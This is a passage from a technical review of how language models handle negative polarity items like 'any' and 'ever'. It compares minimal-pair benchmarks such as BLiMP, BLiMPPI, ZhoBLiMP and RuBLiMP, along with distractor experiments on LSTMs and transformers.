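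Marvin and Linzen called their NPI pairs less successful than their agreement pairs, in which only the form of the verb changes, and said that the frequency differences made the NPI scores harder to interpret. This applies to high scores as well as low ones. Supertags raised the score on the relative-clause pairs from 41% to 73%, which may show that training on syntax helps a network keep track of where "no" is. But a model that only counts word sequences scores 60%, so it is unclear how much of the 73% is due to syntax.

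### Natural sentences with the negation removed

Jumelet and Hupkes started from natural sentences. They searched 11.2 million parsed sentences from Google Books and found 301,836 with "any" or a related word, such as "anyone" or "anything". Using the parse trees, they selected the 112,299 in which that word was in the scope of "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody". In almost nine out of ten of these, the negation follows an auxiliary or modal verb, as in "He didn't have any trouble going along".

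They rewrote each sentence in up to three ways, by taking out the negation, by changing "any" to "some", and by doing both. ("Nobody" became "everybody", and "anymore" dropped out of the comparison because it has no counterpart with "some".)

- Bill did not buy any books.
- \*Bill did buy any books.
- #Bill did not buy some books.
- Bill did buy some books.

"Some" is often a positive polarity item, a word that does not fit easily in the scope of negation. The third sentence is marked with # as odd but not ungrammatical, because it is acceptable when "some" is unstressed and means little more than "a".

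For each version, Jumelet and Hupkes computed the perplexity of the sentence up to and including "any" or "some", and the probability of that word given the words before it. Neither measure includes "books". They made four predictions.

| Prediction | Perplexity | Probability of "any" or "some" |
|---|---|---|
| "Any" is better with the negation than without it | very strong preference, as predicted | the clearest difference of all |
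| With the negation, "any" is better than "some" | strong preference, as predicted | about as clear as the difference above |
| Without the negation, "some" is better than "any" | true of 82.7% of sentences | true of 80.9% |
| "Some" is better without the negation than with it | the opposite of the prediction | true of 69.9% |

The last prediction failed on perplexity because of how the sentences were rewritten. Even when Jumelet and Hupkes left "any" and "some" out of the calculation, the original sentence had a lower perplexity than the version without the negation in 92.7% of cases. Deleting "not" from a sentence that somebody wrote tends to make it less natural. In "Bill did not buy", for example, "did" is there to support "not". Without "not" it becomes emphatic, as if someone had denied that Bill bought books. Comparing the perplexity of a sentence with and without its negation therefore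 favours the negative version. This bias worked against the last prediction and made the first one much easier to confirm.

The two comparisons between "any" and "some" don't have this problem, because the preceding words are identical. Together, they also show that the LSTM's preference between the two words depends on whether a negation came before. If the LSTM always gave "some" a higher probability than "any", it would have done so after the negation too, but there it gave "any" the higher probability.

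In 17 to 19% of the sentences, the LSTM still preferred "any" without the negation. Some of these may not be mistakes. About a quarter of the sentences in the collection have a modal verb, as in "I could not let anything happen to either of them". Without "not", this sentence is strange but grammatical, because "anything" can have its free-choice meaning ("I could let anything at all happen"). Jumelet and Hupkes warn that free-choice uses complicate the diagnosis, but they did not count them separately.

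A more serious limitation is that in 47.2% of the sentences the NPI is only two positions after the licensor, as in "n't have any". Jumelet and Hupkes found that these short distances were mostly responsible for the good results. They reported that the LSTM's preferences weakened as the distance grew and seemed to vanish. They also noted that longer distances are rarer in the corpus, and they had no human judgments for comparison.

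They did not test a 5-gram model on these sentences, which would have been a useful comparison because such a model could have counted the three-word sequence "n't have any". They also did not deliberately put a negation in the wrong place in any of the rewritten sentences, so a network that accepted "any" after every negative word, whatever the structure, could have confirmed all four predictions.

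### Reading scope from the hidden state

Jumelet and Hupkes approached structure in a second experiment, with a probe. They used the parse trees to label every word by its position relative to the licensor's scope:

| The man that died did | n't | have | any | relatives | , but he died peacefully. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | licensor | in scope | NPI | in scope | after |

They ran about 32,000 such sentences through the LSTM, recorded its hidden state after each word, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. The LSTM's output layer also computes weighted sums, so it could in principle use anything this classifier can find.

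The classifier labelled 89.7% of the words in the test set correctly. A second classifier, which used only an additive combination of GloVe vectors, labelled 72.5% correctly. (GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence.) In a further check on 3,000 sentences, the classifier that used the LSTM's hidden states labelled every word correctly in 56.8% of them, and the GloVe classifier did so in 22.1%. One of the sentences with no errors was "I don't think I'm going to come to you for reassurance anymore", in which the scope extends into a second clause and ten words separate "n't" from "anymore".

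The classifier's main difficulty was deciding where the scope ends. With the LSTM's hidden states, it correctly labeled 92% of the words in scope and 75% of the words after it. It got the first word after the scope right 90.3% of the time, so it usually detected the boundary but then mislabeled later words in longer sentences. With GloVe vectors, it correctly labeled 89% of the words in scope, but largely because it overused the "in scope" label, which it also gave to almost half of the words after the scope.

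The LSTM's hidden state carries information about whether a negation has occurred and whether the phrase it applies to has ended. This is more than a word list would provide but less than c-command. In these sentences, the scope starts right after the licensor and often ends at a comma or conjunction, so a network that reacted only to punctuation and words like "but" would do fairly well. Every sentence also contained a negation that licensed the NPI. Jumelet and Hupkes did not test the classifier on a sentence like "The authors that no chefs like have ever been popular", where the scope of "no" ends at a verb without a comma. The LSTM also may not use this information when it predicts "any".

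### How far the two studies disagree

Marvin and Linzen's plot and Jumelet and Hupkes's conditional probabilities both concern the NPI itself, and both indicate that a nearby licensor makes it more probable. The studies' main results differ largely because Marvin and Linzen scored the whole sentence, including the opening words that favoured "most". If they had scored only "ever", their LSTM would probably have passed many more of the simple pairs. A network with no knowledge of "any" could have seemed to pass Jumelet and Hupkes's test if they had relied on perplexity alone, because removing the negation makes most sentences less probable even without an NPI.

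The choice of words also matters. "Not" or "n't" with "any" is about the most common combination of licensor and NPI in English, so it is unsurprising that a network learns it. "No authors have ever" is a rarer sequence, and replacing "no" with "most" introduces a word with its own typical continuations. Deleting "not" avoids introducing a new word, but the resulting sentence is constructed rather than natural.

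An average score also means different things for natural and template sentences. A collection of natural sentences contains each construction as often as people use it, so an LSTM that handles "didn't have any" and little else gets a high score. In a set of template sentences, the designer decides how much each construction counts. Marvin and Linzen made forty times as many relative-clause pairs as simple ones, although sentences like "No authors that the chefs like have ever been popular" must be very rare in books. The natural sentences better indicate how often an LSTM will make mistakes on ordinary text, but of the sentences discussed here, only the relative-clause pairs test whether an LSTM distinguishes a negation that c-commands the NPI from one that doesn't.

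### The same test with other networks

Marvin and Linzen concluded that there was considerable room for improvement over LSTMs. Two later groups ran the same pairs on new networks, and their results mostly contradict the stronger claim that LSTMs can't learn NPI licensing.

In *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019) searched systematically for good training settings, then trained an LSTM of the same size on the same Wikipedia text. They trained it ten times with different random seeds, which affect things like the network's initial weights. They also trained a smaller LSTM on about a fifth of the text.

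Their main interest was the recurrent neural network grammar, a different kind of model that generates a sentence together with its phrase tree. At each step it opens a phrase, adds a word or closes a phrase, and when it closes a phrase it condenses the contents into one vector. These networks are slow to train, so Kuncoro and colleagues trained theirs on the smaller set of sentences and then used it as a teacher for an ordinary LSTM, a technique called distillation. The student LSTM was trained without trees, learning at every word from the word that actually came next and from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible next words.

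In *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, Noji and Takamura (2020) trained a three-layer LSTM on the same text as the original LSTM, using five random seeds. The two models had about the same number of weights.

The table gives the average scores, with the standard deviation between runs where there was more than one. Perplexity is on held-out Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity | Simple pairs | Relative-clause pairs |
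|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Marvin and Linzen) | 78.7 | 40% | 41% |
| LSTM (Kuncoro and colleagues) | 53.7 | 96% ± 4 | 75% ± 12 |
| Smaller LSTM, a fifth of the text | 94.5 | 93% ± 6 | 82% ± 9 |
| Neural network grammar, a fifth of the text | 92.3 | 28% ± 5 | 78% ± 6 |
| LSTM distilled from the grammar | 56.7 | 94% ± 4 | 91% ± 7 |
| Three-layer LSTM (Noji and Takamura) | 49.5 | 99.2% ± 0.7 | 63.5% ± 15.0 |
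| People | | 98% | 81% |

On the simple pairs, the new LSTMs scored at about human level, while Marvin and Linzen's had scored below chance with the same kind of network and training text. Kuncoro and colleagues attribute their models' lower perplexity to differences in optimization and code. But lower perplexity can't explain the better NPI scores, because the smaller of the new LSTMs had a higher perplexity than Marvin and Linzen's and still got 93%.

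Noji and Takamura also note that they trained their LSTM on separate sentences, as Kuncoro and colleagues did, whereas the 2018 network learned from continuous documents. The test consists of isolated sentences, so training on separate sentences may have given the later networks an advantage, especially on the simple pairs, where so much depends on the probability of the first word.

On the relative-clause pairs, however, a standard deviation of 12 or 15 points means that networks with the same design, text and settings can score anywhere from near chance to better than people, depending on the random seed. With five or ten runs, the averages of 63.5%, 75% and 82% are too uncertain to rank the three LSTMs or to suggest that less text is better. Even Marvin and Linzen's 41% would be an unlikely but not extraordinary score for a single run of Noji and Takamura's network. Perplexity varied by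 only about 0.2 between runs, so it doesn't reveal these differences. Most early NPI scores come from single runs, which Kuncoro and colleagues warn against reporting.

The grammar network's results show that a model can track a sentence's structure without learning what licenses "ever". It averaged 95% on subject-verb agreement, well above the LSTMs, but only 28% on the simple NPI pairs. A score so far below half means that the network systematically gave the bad sentence a higher probability, perhaps because, as with the 5-gram model, "most" is a more likely opening than "no".

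Noji and Takamura found a similar separation between agreement and NPIs. They added examples of wrong verb forms and wrong reflexive pronouns to the training, and penalized the LSTM unless it gave the right word a much higher probability than the wrong one. Agreement across a relative clause of the same type rose from 84.5% to 93.7%. The NPI score across such clauses went from 63.5% to 64.1%, a difference within the spread between runs, so an LSTM can evidently get better at remembering a subject across a relative clause without getting better at remembering "no". The extra training did not include NPI errors, because in the NPI pairs the word that differs comes before "ever", and most of their methods compare two words after the same context.

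The distilled LSTM is the best evidence that the architecture isn't the obstacle. It had the same design as the ordinary LSTM and used the same text, but it got 91% on the relative-clause pairs, above the human score. Distillation alone doesn't explain the gain, because when Kuncoro and colleagues used an ordinary LSTM as the teacher, the student got only 70%. But when they trained the student on a fifth of the text, having the grammar network as a teacher didn't help, and the student's scores of 84% and 73% were below those of the smaller LSTM without a teacher. An LSTM can thus learn to prefer the right sentence in these pairs, but training it to predict the next word in 90 million words of Wikipedia doesn't reliably teach it to.

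It is less certain that even the best of these networks learned anything about "ever", because all of them were still choosing between whole sentences whose other words differ in frequency. Deleting "ever" from both sentences would be a simple control. "No authors that the chefs like have been popular" and "The authors that no chefs like have been popular" are both grammatical, so if a network prefers the first as often as it did with "ever" included, its score does not measure knowledge of NPIs. Jumelet and Hupkes found the 92.7% by running the equivalent check on their natural sentences, but neither Kuncoro and colleagues nor Noji and Takamura report one for the template pairs. Later experiments with distractors measure the surprisal of "ever" alone, which excludes the opening words from the score.

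## Minimal-pair benchmarks: BLiMP and its multilingual successors

Marvin and Linzen built their NPI pairs from a short list of words, so the frequency of a few words could determine a model's results on a whole set. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), applied the same method to far more words and constructions. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each. Seven sets concern NPIs, four concern quantifiers, and the rest cover agreement, pronouns, question formation and other parts of English grammar.

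For each set, linguists wrote a template, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and phrases. Some of the sentences are silly ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally silly. As a check, twenty people judged five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of these pairs, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time.

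Warstadt and colleagues tested four models by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences:

- a 5-gram model that learned from 3.1 billion words of news
- the LSTM that Jumelet and Hupkes had tested, which learned from 83 million words of Wikipedia
- Transformer-XL, a left-to-right transformer that learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia
- a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, which learned from roughly 8 billion words of web pages

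The table gives one pair from each of the eleven sets, with a slash separating the two versions, and the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good sentence. The last column gives the percentage for individual people.

| What the set isolates | Example pair | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question as licensor | Should Monica ever grin? / \*Monica should ever grin. | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67 | 98 |
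| "Ever" against another adverb, after "have" | Even these trucks have often / \*ever slowed. | 47 | 54 | 61 | 55 | 83 |
| "Ever" against another adverb, without "have" | Many skateboards also / \*ever roll. | 47 | 54 | 48 | 62 | 98 |
| "Only" as licensor | Only / \*Even Bill would ever complain. | 57 | 93 | 80 | 100 | 92 |
| The scope of "only" | Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. / \*Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes. | 30 | 36 | 45 | 85 | 72 |
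| "Not" as licensor | Those banks had not / \*really ever lied. | 93 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 93 |
| The scope of "not" | Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches. / \*Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches. | 45 | 23 | 53 | 95 | 81 |
| Average of the NPI sets | | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There aren't many / \*all lights darkening. | 91 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 94 |
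| Quantifiers after "there is", with a change of word order | Each book is there disturbing Margaret. / \*There is each book disturbing Margaret. | 62 | 16 | 14 | 24 | 76 |
| "At least" under "no" | No man has revealed more than / \*at least five forks. | 45 | 63 | 84 | 84 | 91 |
| "At most" under "no" | An / \*No actor arrived at at most six lakes. | 17 | 83 | 85 | 78 | 85 |
| Average of the quantifier sets | | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |

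### What the separate sets reveal

The smaller models' NPI averages are near 50%, but most of their separate scores are not, so the averages are weak evidence that these models knew next to nothing about NPIs. On the question pairs, three of the four models almost always preferred sentences like "Monica should ever grin". Not knowing how "ever" works wouldn't by itself produce a score of 1% or 2%. The more likely cause is that news and Wikipedia contain few questions, so their sentences rarely begin with phrases like "Should Monica". GPT-2 learned from web pages, where people ask more questions, and scored 67%. Without the question pairs, the LSTM's NPI average rises from 51.7% to 60%.

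Something similar must have happened with "There is each book disturbing Margaret". The acceptable version, "Each book is there disturbing Margaret", is itself odd, while "there is" is among the most common openings in English. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that designers have to control minimal pairs for length and word frequency. BLiMP matches the vocabulary of the two sentences, but this can't correct for a difference in word order.

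In the two sets that compare "ever" with another adverb, neither sentence in a pair contains a licensor, so a model passes if it gives "ever" a lower probability than whatever adverb the program happened to pick. GPT-2 passed on 55% of the pairs in one set and 62% in the other. Yet in pairs like "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", it preferred the sentence with "only" all or nearly all of the time. It had evidently learned that "only" makes "ever" more probable, but not that almost any other adverb is better than "ever" when there is no licensor.

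In both scope sets, the bad sentence also contains the licensor. The LSTM preferred the bad sentence in most of these pairs, and GPT-2 did better than individual people. GPT-2's 95% with "not" is less impressive than its 85% with "only", because the good sentence has "not" directly before "ever", and a model that simply gives the sequence "not ever" a high probability would pass. With "only", the licensor is closer to "ever" in the bad sentence than in the good one. The 5-gram model's 30% also suggests that word frequencies favour the bad sentence on balance, so GPT-2 probably reached 85% despite them. People chose the bad sentence in more than a quarter of their judgments.

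A model may do well on the first of the two sets on "at least" and "at most" simply because "more than" is more probable than "at least" before a number. It would then also prefer "more than" after "a man has revealed", where both phrases are acceptable. The second set avoids this problem, but the sentences in each pair differ only in "an" and "no", so any general preference between those words affects the score. The 5-gram model's 17% probably reflects such a preference, since the model has hardly any way of connecting "no" to "at most".

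Warstadt and colleagues suggest that the results on NPIs and quantifiers are weak because the rules, which semantic theories often explain by presuppositions and contradictions, are too abstract for a language model to learn easily. This may be true in general, but it doesn't explain the lowest scores. The three neural models scored between 94% and 99% on one "there" set and between 14% and 24% on the other, although both sets test the same restriction on quantifiers.

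They also rescored some sets using only the probability of the critical word. The averages were about the same, though individual sets sometimes differed. They warn against treating a high score on any one set as evidence of human-like knowledge, and recommend looking at several sets that test the same rule.

### More text, larger models

Warstadt and colleagues tested how the amount of training text affects scores by retraining the LSTM and Transformer-XL on ten smaller amounts of Wikipedia, from 64 million tokens down to 125,000, with five random samples of each size. Each doubling of the text raised the LSTM's score on reflexive pronoun agreement by about 6 points. On NPIs, each doubling raised the LSTM's score by 0.8 points and Transformer-XL's by 0.6. They estimated that, at that rate, the two networks would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on NPIs and on the other hardest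 phenomenon, the restrictions on moving question words.

BLiMP's own GPT-2 result already suggested otherwise. GPT-2 was trained on about a hundred times as much text as the LSTM, which is between six and seven doublings. At 0.8 points per doubling, it should have scored about 5 points higher on NPIs, but it scored 27 points higher. About 9 of those 27 points come from the question pairs alone, so the kind of text probably mattered as well as the amount. The difference in architecture may also have helped. The number of weights apparently did not, since four versions of GPT-2 had nearly the same accuracy even though the largest had 13 times as many weights as the smallest.

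In *ZhoBLiMP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found the same levelling-off in two newer model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The models' overall scores on English BLiMP stopped rising somewhere between 410 million and 1 billion weights. An average over 67 sets doesn't show how these models do on the eleven sets in the table, and some of those, such as the pairs with "each book", would be a poor test for any model. For English NPIs, though, the LSTM and GPT-2 figures are out of date. Even a model with 1 billion weights gets 98% on a newer collection of natural sentences.

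### Natural sentences in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for Polarity Items (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. BLiMP's NPI pairs all use "ever", whereas BLiMPPI uses whatever NPIs each language has. Most of its sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of parsed text in many languages. The English and Dutch data also include examples from two existing NPI databases.

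They made the pairs in three steps.

1. They listed the NPIs of each language from the linguistic literature. Where they had no usable list, a program looked for pronouns, determiners and adverbs that occur mostly in licensing contexts. The team set the cut-off language by language, by checking that it kept the words for "nobody", "nothing" and the like.
2. A second program looked for the licensor, first in the NPI's own clause and then in the clause above. In a sentence that begins "I don't think", it can connect "n't" to an "ever" in the clause after "think". It doesn't look beyond the edge of a relative or adverbial clause. The team discarded sentences in which two licensors had overlapping scopes.
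3. The program then removed the licensor, or replaced it with a word that doesn't license NPIs.

These are three of the English pairs:

- It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore. / \*It suddenly did seem to matter anymore.
- Have you sent this to congress yet? / \*You have sent this to congress yet.
- I had hardly ever spoken to him before. / \*I had easily ever spoken to him before.

Turkish marks negation with a suffix, so the program changes the verb form, turning *yapmadı* ("didn't do") into *yaptı* ("did"). Finnish negation alters too much of the sentence for this to work, so the program keeps the negation and replaces the NPI with an ordinary word for "someone". The test items omit conditionals and comparisons as licensors in every language, because it is hard to remove an "if" and leave a comparable sentence.

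In 21 of the 33 languages, the items are words like Polish *nikt* ("nobody"), which needs a negated verb. *Nikt nie przyszedł*, literally "nobody not came", is bad without *nie*. Linguists call this negative concord. Such words go with negation and seldom with questions, conditionals or comparisons, so a learner can treat the requirement much like agreement. Güven and colleagues defensibly count them as a subtype of NPI, but these languages supply 78% of the pairs, so most of the benchmark does little to test whether a model has grasped what "no", "if" and "few" have in common.

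Native speakers or linguists vetted the pairs for seven languages during development. For 17 other languages, readers judged samples of up to 30 pairs and flagged those without the intended contrast. They flagged 9.6% overall, with rates of 0% to 7% in the negative-concord languages, 20% in German and 30% in English.

The English figure comes from a single reader, who flagged 9 of 30 pairs. It is not an estimate for the whole English set, because each sample included ten pairs in which models most strongly preferred the supposedly bad sentence and ten in which they most strongly preferred the good one. The reader's flags did reveal two systematic mistakes. First, "anyone" often has a free-choice reading, so "She talks to anyone" is fine without a licensor. Second, replacing "without" with "with" produced sentences like "They sat there for a short time with saying anything", which is bad with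 or without an NPI because "with saying" isn't English. The team removed "anyone", restricted the replacement to cases like "without any sense of shame", and corrected or discarded the other flagged pairs.

### Scores by language and training text

Güven and colleagues tested twelve multilingual models from five families, with between 1 and 70 billion weights. On English, each model missed two to four of the 212 pairs. Mean accuracy over all languages and models was 92.0%, and the best model, Gemma-3 with 27 billion weights, averaged 97.9%. Icelandic had the lowest mean, at 77.7%, followed by Norwegian Nynorsk at 83.1% and Slovak at 84.3%. Each language counts equally in the overall mean, so Indonesian, with 6 pairs, affects it as much as Russian, with 4,199.

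The amount of text in a language seems to matter more than the size of the model. Goldfish models, which are small and each trained on a single language, averaged 94.8% when trained on the equivalent of 1 gigabyte of text, slightly above Llama-3.1 with 70 billion weights. Among the multilingual models, the scores of Llama, Qwen and Aya correlated with each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The scores of Gemma and Apertus, whose developers made a point of including many languages, did not. The multilingual models scored only 0.3 points higher on languages with negative concord, while the Goldfish models scored about 3 points higher.

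Language models need less exposure to learn subject-verb agreement than to learn NPIs. On the 28 languages that BLiMPPI shares with MultiBLiMP, a benchmark of subject-verb agreement, six models averaged 89.7% on NPIs and 94.4% on agreement. The gap disappeared for the largest Gemma model and reached 11 points for OLMo-2, which was also the weakest of the six on agreement in several languages.

Even so, models can learn the ordinary cases from fairly little text. The team tracked seven monolingual models as they trained on about 20 million words each, repeated ten times, and six stopped improving by the fifth saved checkpoint. Twenty million words is far less than the BLiMP figure of 10²⁰, but the two results don't contradict each other because they come from different pairs.

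The exception was Turkish, which rose above chance only at the fourth checkpoint. Turkish licensing is very regular, and Güven and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the models split words into tokens. The suffix *-ma* can mark negation, as in *duymadı* ("didn't hear"), or turn a verb into a noun, as in *duymayı* ("hearing", as an object). The Goldfish model represents both words with the same first token, *duyma*, which makes the negated verb hard to distinguish from the noun. With 100 megabytes of text, it scored 62.7% on Turkish, its lowest score in any language. The seventh monolingual model splits the words before *-ma* and ended at 75.5% after training on less text.

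### Distance and licensing entropy

Accuracy fell as the number of tokens between the licensor and the NPI grew. The drop appeared in every model but was smaller in the larger ones, and it is consistent with what Jumelet and Hupkes found in their LSTM.

A second measure concerns how varied an NPI's licensors are, since an item with fewer kinds of licensor should be easier to learn. Güven and colleagues call this measure licensing entropy:

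H(ℓ) = −Σₑ pₑ log₂ pₑ

Here ℓ is the item and pₑ is the share of its occurrences in environment e, such as negation or questions. Occurrences in which the program found no licensor count as one more environment. An item that appears only under negation has an entropy of 0 bits. If half of its occurrences are under negation, a quarter in questions and a quarter in neither, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The team applied the measure to the 89 of 173 items that they had found with a licensor at least 40 times.

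The evidence for the prediction is weak. Higher entropy went with significantly lower accuracy in the larger Goldfish models, but in only one of the twelve multilingual models, the largest Gemma. In the models whose scores follow Common Crawl, higher entropy went with higher accuracy. Many of the high-entropy items are Dutch or English, and these models were trained on a great deal of English, so the language could be hiding the effect of the item. The measure is also noisy. In the languages without negative concord, the program found a licensor for only 56% of the occurrences of NPIs. The rest include free-choice uses and NPIs whose licensors it missed, and both can raise an item's entropy without making its licensing more varied.

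### What a high score shows when a 5-gram model solves two thirds

Whether a pair was "n-gram solvable" predicted a model's mistakes better than any of these properties. Güven and colleagues also trained a 5-gram model for each language and called a pair n-gram solvable if that model preferred the good sentence. These models did so in 8,456 pairs, about two thirds of the total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over languages.

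| Model | All pairs | Pairs the 5-gram model solves | Pairs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 megabytes of text | 86.5 | 93.5 | 73.6 |
| Goldfish, 1 gigabyte of text | 94.8 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion weights | 87.9 | 92.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion weights | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Mean of the twelve multilingual models | 92.0 | 94.5 | 87.7 |
| The same mean, English only | 98.5 | 99.6 | 96.7 |

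The 5-gram model could have reached its score of 66% if it settled only about a third of the pairs by counting short sequences and guessed the rest, since a guess is right half the time (0.32 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.66). But its errors aren't really random, because in Persian it was right only 34% of the time. This is probably because Persian marks negation with a prefix on the verb. A model that counts whole words can't relate the negated verb to the plain one, and it will often prefer the plain verb just because it is more common.

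The last column is therefore more informative. In those pairs, the frequencies of short sequences favour the bad sentence, but the large models still mostly get them right. In English, the twelve models got between 76 and 78 of the 80 such pairs right, so stored sequences of up to five words can't explain their scores.

BLiMPPI's altered sentences usually contain no licensor at all, so a model could also do well on them by accepting an NPI after any negation, regardless of sentence structure. The same is true of Jumelet and Hupkes's rewritten sentences.

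Alternatively, models may prefer a sentence that a person wrote to one that a program altered. Jumelet and Hupkes's LSTM usually did, even when "any" was left out of the calculation. Güven and colleagues checked a related worry, that deleting a word makes the bad sentence shorter and so more probable. In the seven languages with both kinds of pair, the multilingual models scored 90.8% when the program deleted the licensor and 93.1% when it replaced it, so the shorter sentences weren't easier to reject. But a replacement can also make a sentence unnatural, as "easily ever" does. Güven and colleagues don't report scores for the same pairs without the NPI, which would be the obvious control.

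### Chinese and Russian pairs that keep the negation

Some of the Chinese pairs in ZhoBLiMP rule out the simplest of these shortcuts. The benchmark has 118 sets of 300 template pairs, and nine of the sets test NPIs. One pair corresponds to "Nobody came" and "\*Anyone didn't come". Both sentences contain the same words, including *méiyǒu* ("not") and *rènhé rén* ("any person"), in a different order.

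Recent models do much worse here than on BLiMPPI. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 73.7% on the nine NPI sets, while people scored 93.3%. On BLiMPPI's Chinese pairs, the twelve multilingual models averaged 92.4%. BLiMPPI has only 34 Chinese pairs and was tested on different models, but the difference between the models' scores on the two benchmarks is large enough to suggest that the design of the pairs matters a good deal. The highest NPI score that Liu and colleagues list is 81.8%, from a 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained on Chinese books.

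That leaves the NPI score 11.5 points below the human score, the fifth-largest gap among the benchmark's 15 phenomena. The gap for quantifiers is more than twice as large. The benchmark's quantifier items include the Chinese version of "No one ate more than / \*at least nine candies". Qwen2.5's quantifier score was 31.5% with half a billion parameters and 71.2% with 32 billion, while people agreed with the intended answers 96.4% of the time. In English BLiMP, GPT-2's NPI score was the fourth lowest among twelve phenomena, and its quantifier score was lower.

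Liu and colleagues also followed one NPI set through training. The good sentence means "That man will do what?" and the bad one "Any man will do what?", which is bad because this kind of question doesn't license *rènhé* ("any"). Accuracy first fell and then recovered. Early on, the model came to assign "any man" a higher probability than "that man", but the rest of the question was about equally probable after either. Later "that man" became the more probable subject, and after about 100 million tokens the rest of the question also became less probable after "any man". Only this last change clearly concerns licensing, because the subject comes before the words that show what kind of sentence it is. A score for the whole sentence doesn't isolate that change, because it combines the probability of the subject with that of the rest.

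Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), in *RuBLiMP*, made 45 sets of 1,000 Russian pairs by altering natural sentences. Russian has negative concord, and three of the sets break its rules in different ways:

- They move *ne* ("not") from the verb to another phrase, so that *nikto* ("nobody") no longer has a negated verb.
- They replace a negative pronoun with an indefinite one and keep the negation, as in "He never / \*ever doesn't go to the theatre", to translate word for word.
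- They put a negative pronoun into a sentence without negation, as in "Petr was once / \*never in Moscow", where the Russian verb has no *ne*.

Negation was among the harder phenomena for the 25 models, mainly because of the second set. Most models did well on the third, where the negative pronoun appears without the negation that accompanies it nearly everywhere else. A model can detect that error from a stored association between the two. In the second set, the model has to reject an indefinite pronoun, which is common in other contexts, because a negation is present. BLiMPPI's Russian pairs are closer to the third set, since they remove *ne* from sentences with words like *nikto*, and the multilingual models average 98.7% on them.

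A model that saw the original sentence in training may prefer it for that reason rather than for its grammar. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore also filtered out sentences that any of the 25 models seemed to have seen, judging by the probability each model gave the sentence's least expected words. Across the whole benchmark, average accuracy was 6.9 points lower on the remaining sentences than on a random sample. Such a filter favors sentences with rarer words, which may explain part of the drop. BLiMPPI's sentences come mostly from public treebanks, so some models were probably trained on the original sentences, but few can have been trained on the altered ones.

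## Tests with a negation in the wrong position, in models and in people

In each of Marvin and Linzen's relative-clause pairs, the bad sentence has a "no" in the wrong position, but the score for the whole sentence also depends on how frequent the other words are. Later experiments use four versions of each sentence and score only the NPI.

### The four-way design

The sentences below come from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020). The numbers are invented surprisals of "any", in bits, for three imaginary learners. One follows the structural rule, one expects "any" after every negative word, and one follows the rule but is also influenced by a negation in the wrong position.

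| | Sentence | Structural rule | Any negative word | Rule, but swayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | \*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck. | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| C | \*The managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D | No managers that respected no guard have had any luck. | 5 | 5 | 5 |

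In A and D, the "no" at the start c-commands "any". In B, the only "no" is inside the relative clause, where it is a distractor. D is clumsy but grammatical. Two averages describe how a learner responds to the two positions, where S is the surprisal of "any":

licensing effect = ½ [(S_C − S_A) + (S_B − S_D)]

distractor effect = ½ [(S_C − S_B) + (S_A − S_D)]

The learner with the structural rule has a licensing effect of ½ (7 + 7) = 7 bits and a distractor effect of ½ (0 + 0) = 0. For the learner that responds to any negative word, both effects are ½ (7 + 0) = 3.5 bits. The third learner has a licensing effect of 5.5 bits and a distractor effect of 1.5. All three have a clear licensing effect, so the distractor effect is needed to distinguish them.

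### LSTMs with and without syntax trees

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) tried this design on two LSTMs in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*. One was the Wikipedia network that Jumelet and Hupkes also tested, and the other was a much larger network trained on about 800 million words. They used 26 sets of sentences like "The bill that no senator likes has ever found support", with either "ever" or "any" as the NPI.

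A "no" at the start of the sentence made both NPIs less surprising in both networks (the licensing effect), but so did a "no" in the relative clause (the distractor effect). The distractor effect had stronger statistical support, with p < 0.001 for each network and each NPI, while the p-values for the licensing effect went up to 0.03. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) report in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* that the distractor effect was also at least as large. Both networks therefore behaved much like the imaginary learner that expects an NPI after any negative word. Jumelet and Hupkes had found information about the scope of negation in the smaller network's hidden state, but the network evidently makes little use of it when predicting "ever" after a relative clause.

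Futrell and colleagues also tested a Japanese LSTM on *shika*, which means "only" when it combines with a negated verb. *Shika* comes before its licensor, so the network has to predict a later negation instead of keeping track of an earlier one. In simple sentences, *shika* made a negated verb more probable. But when *shika* was in an embedded clause whose verb was not negated, the network then assigned a higher probability to a negation on the main verb, which is in the wrong clause. This is less clearly a mistake than the English one, because linguists report that some sentences of this kind are acceptable, depending on the grammatical role of the phrase with *shika*.

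Wilcox and colleagues asked whether syntax trees would help. They trained three networks on the same 950,000 words of news:

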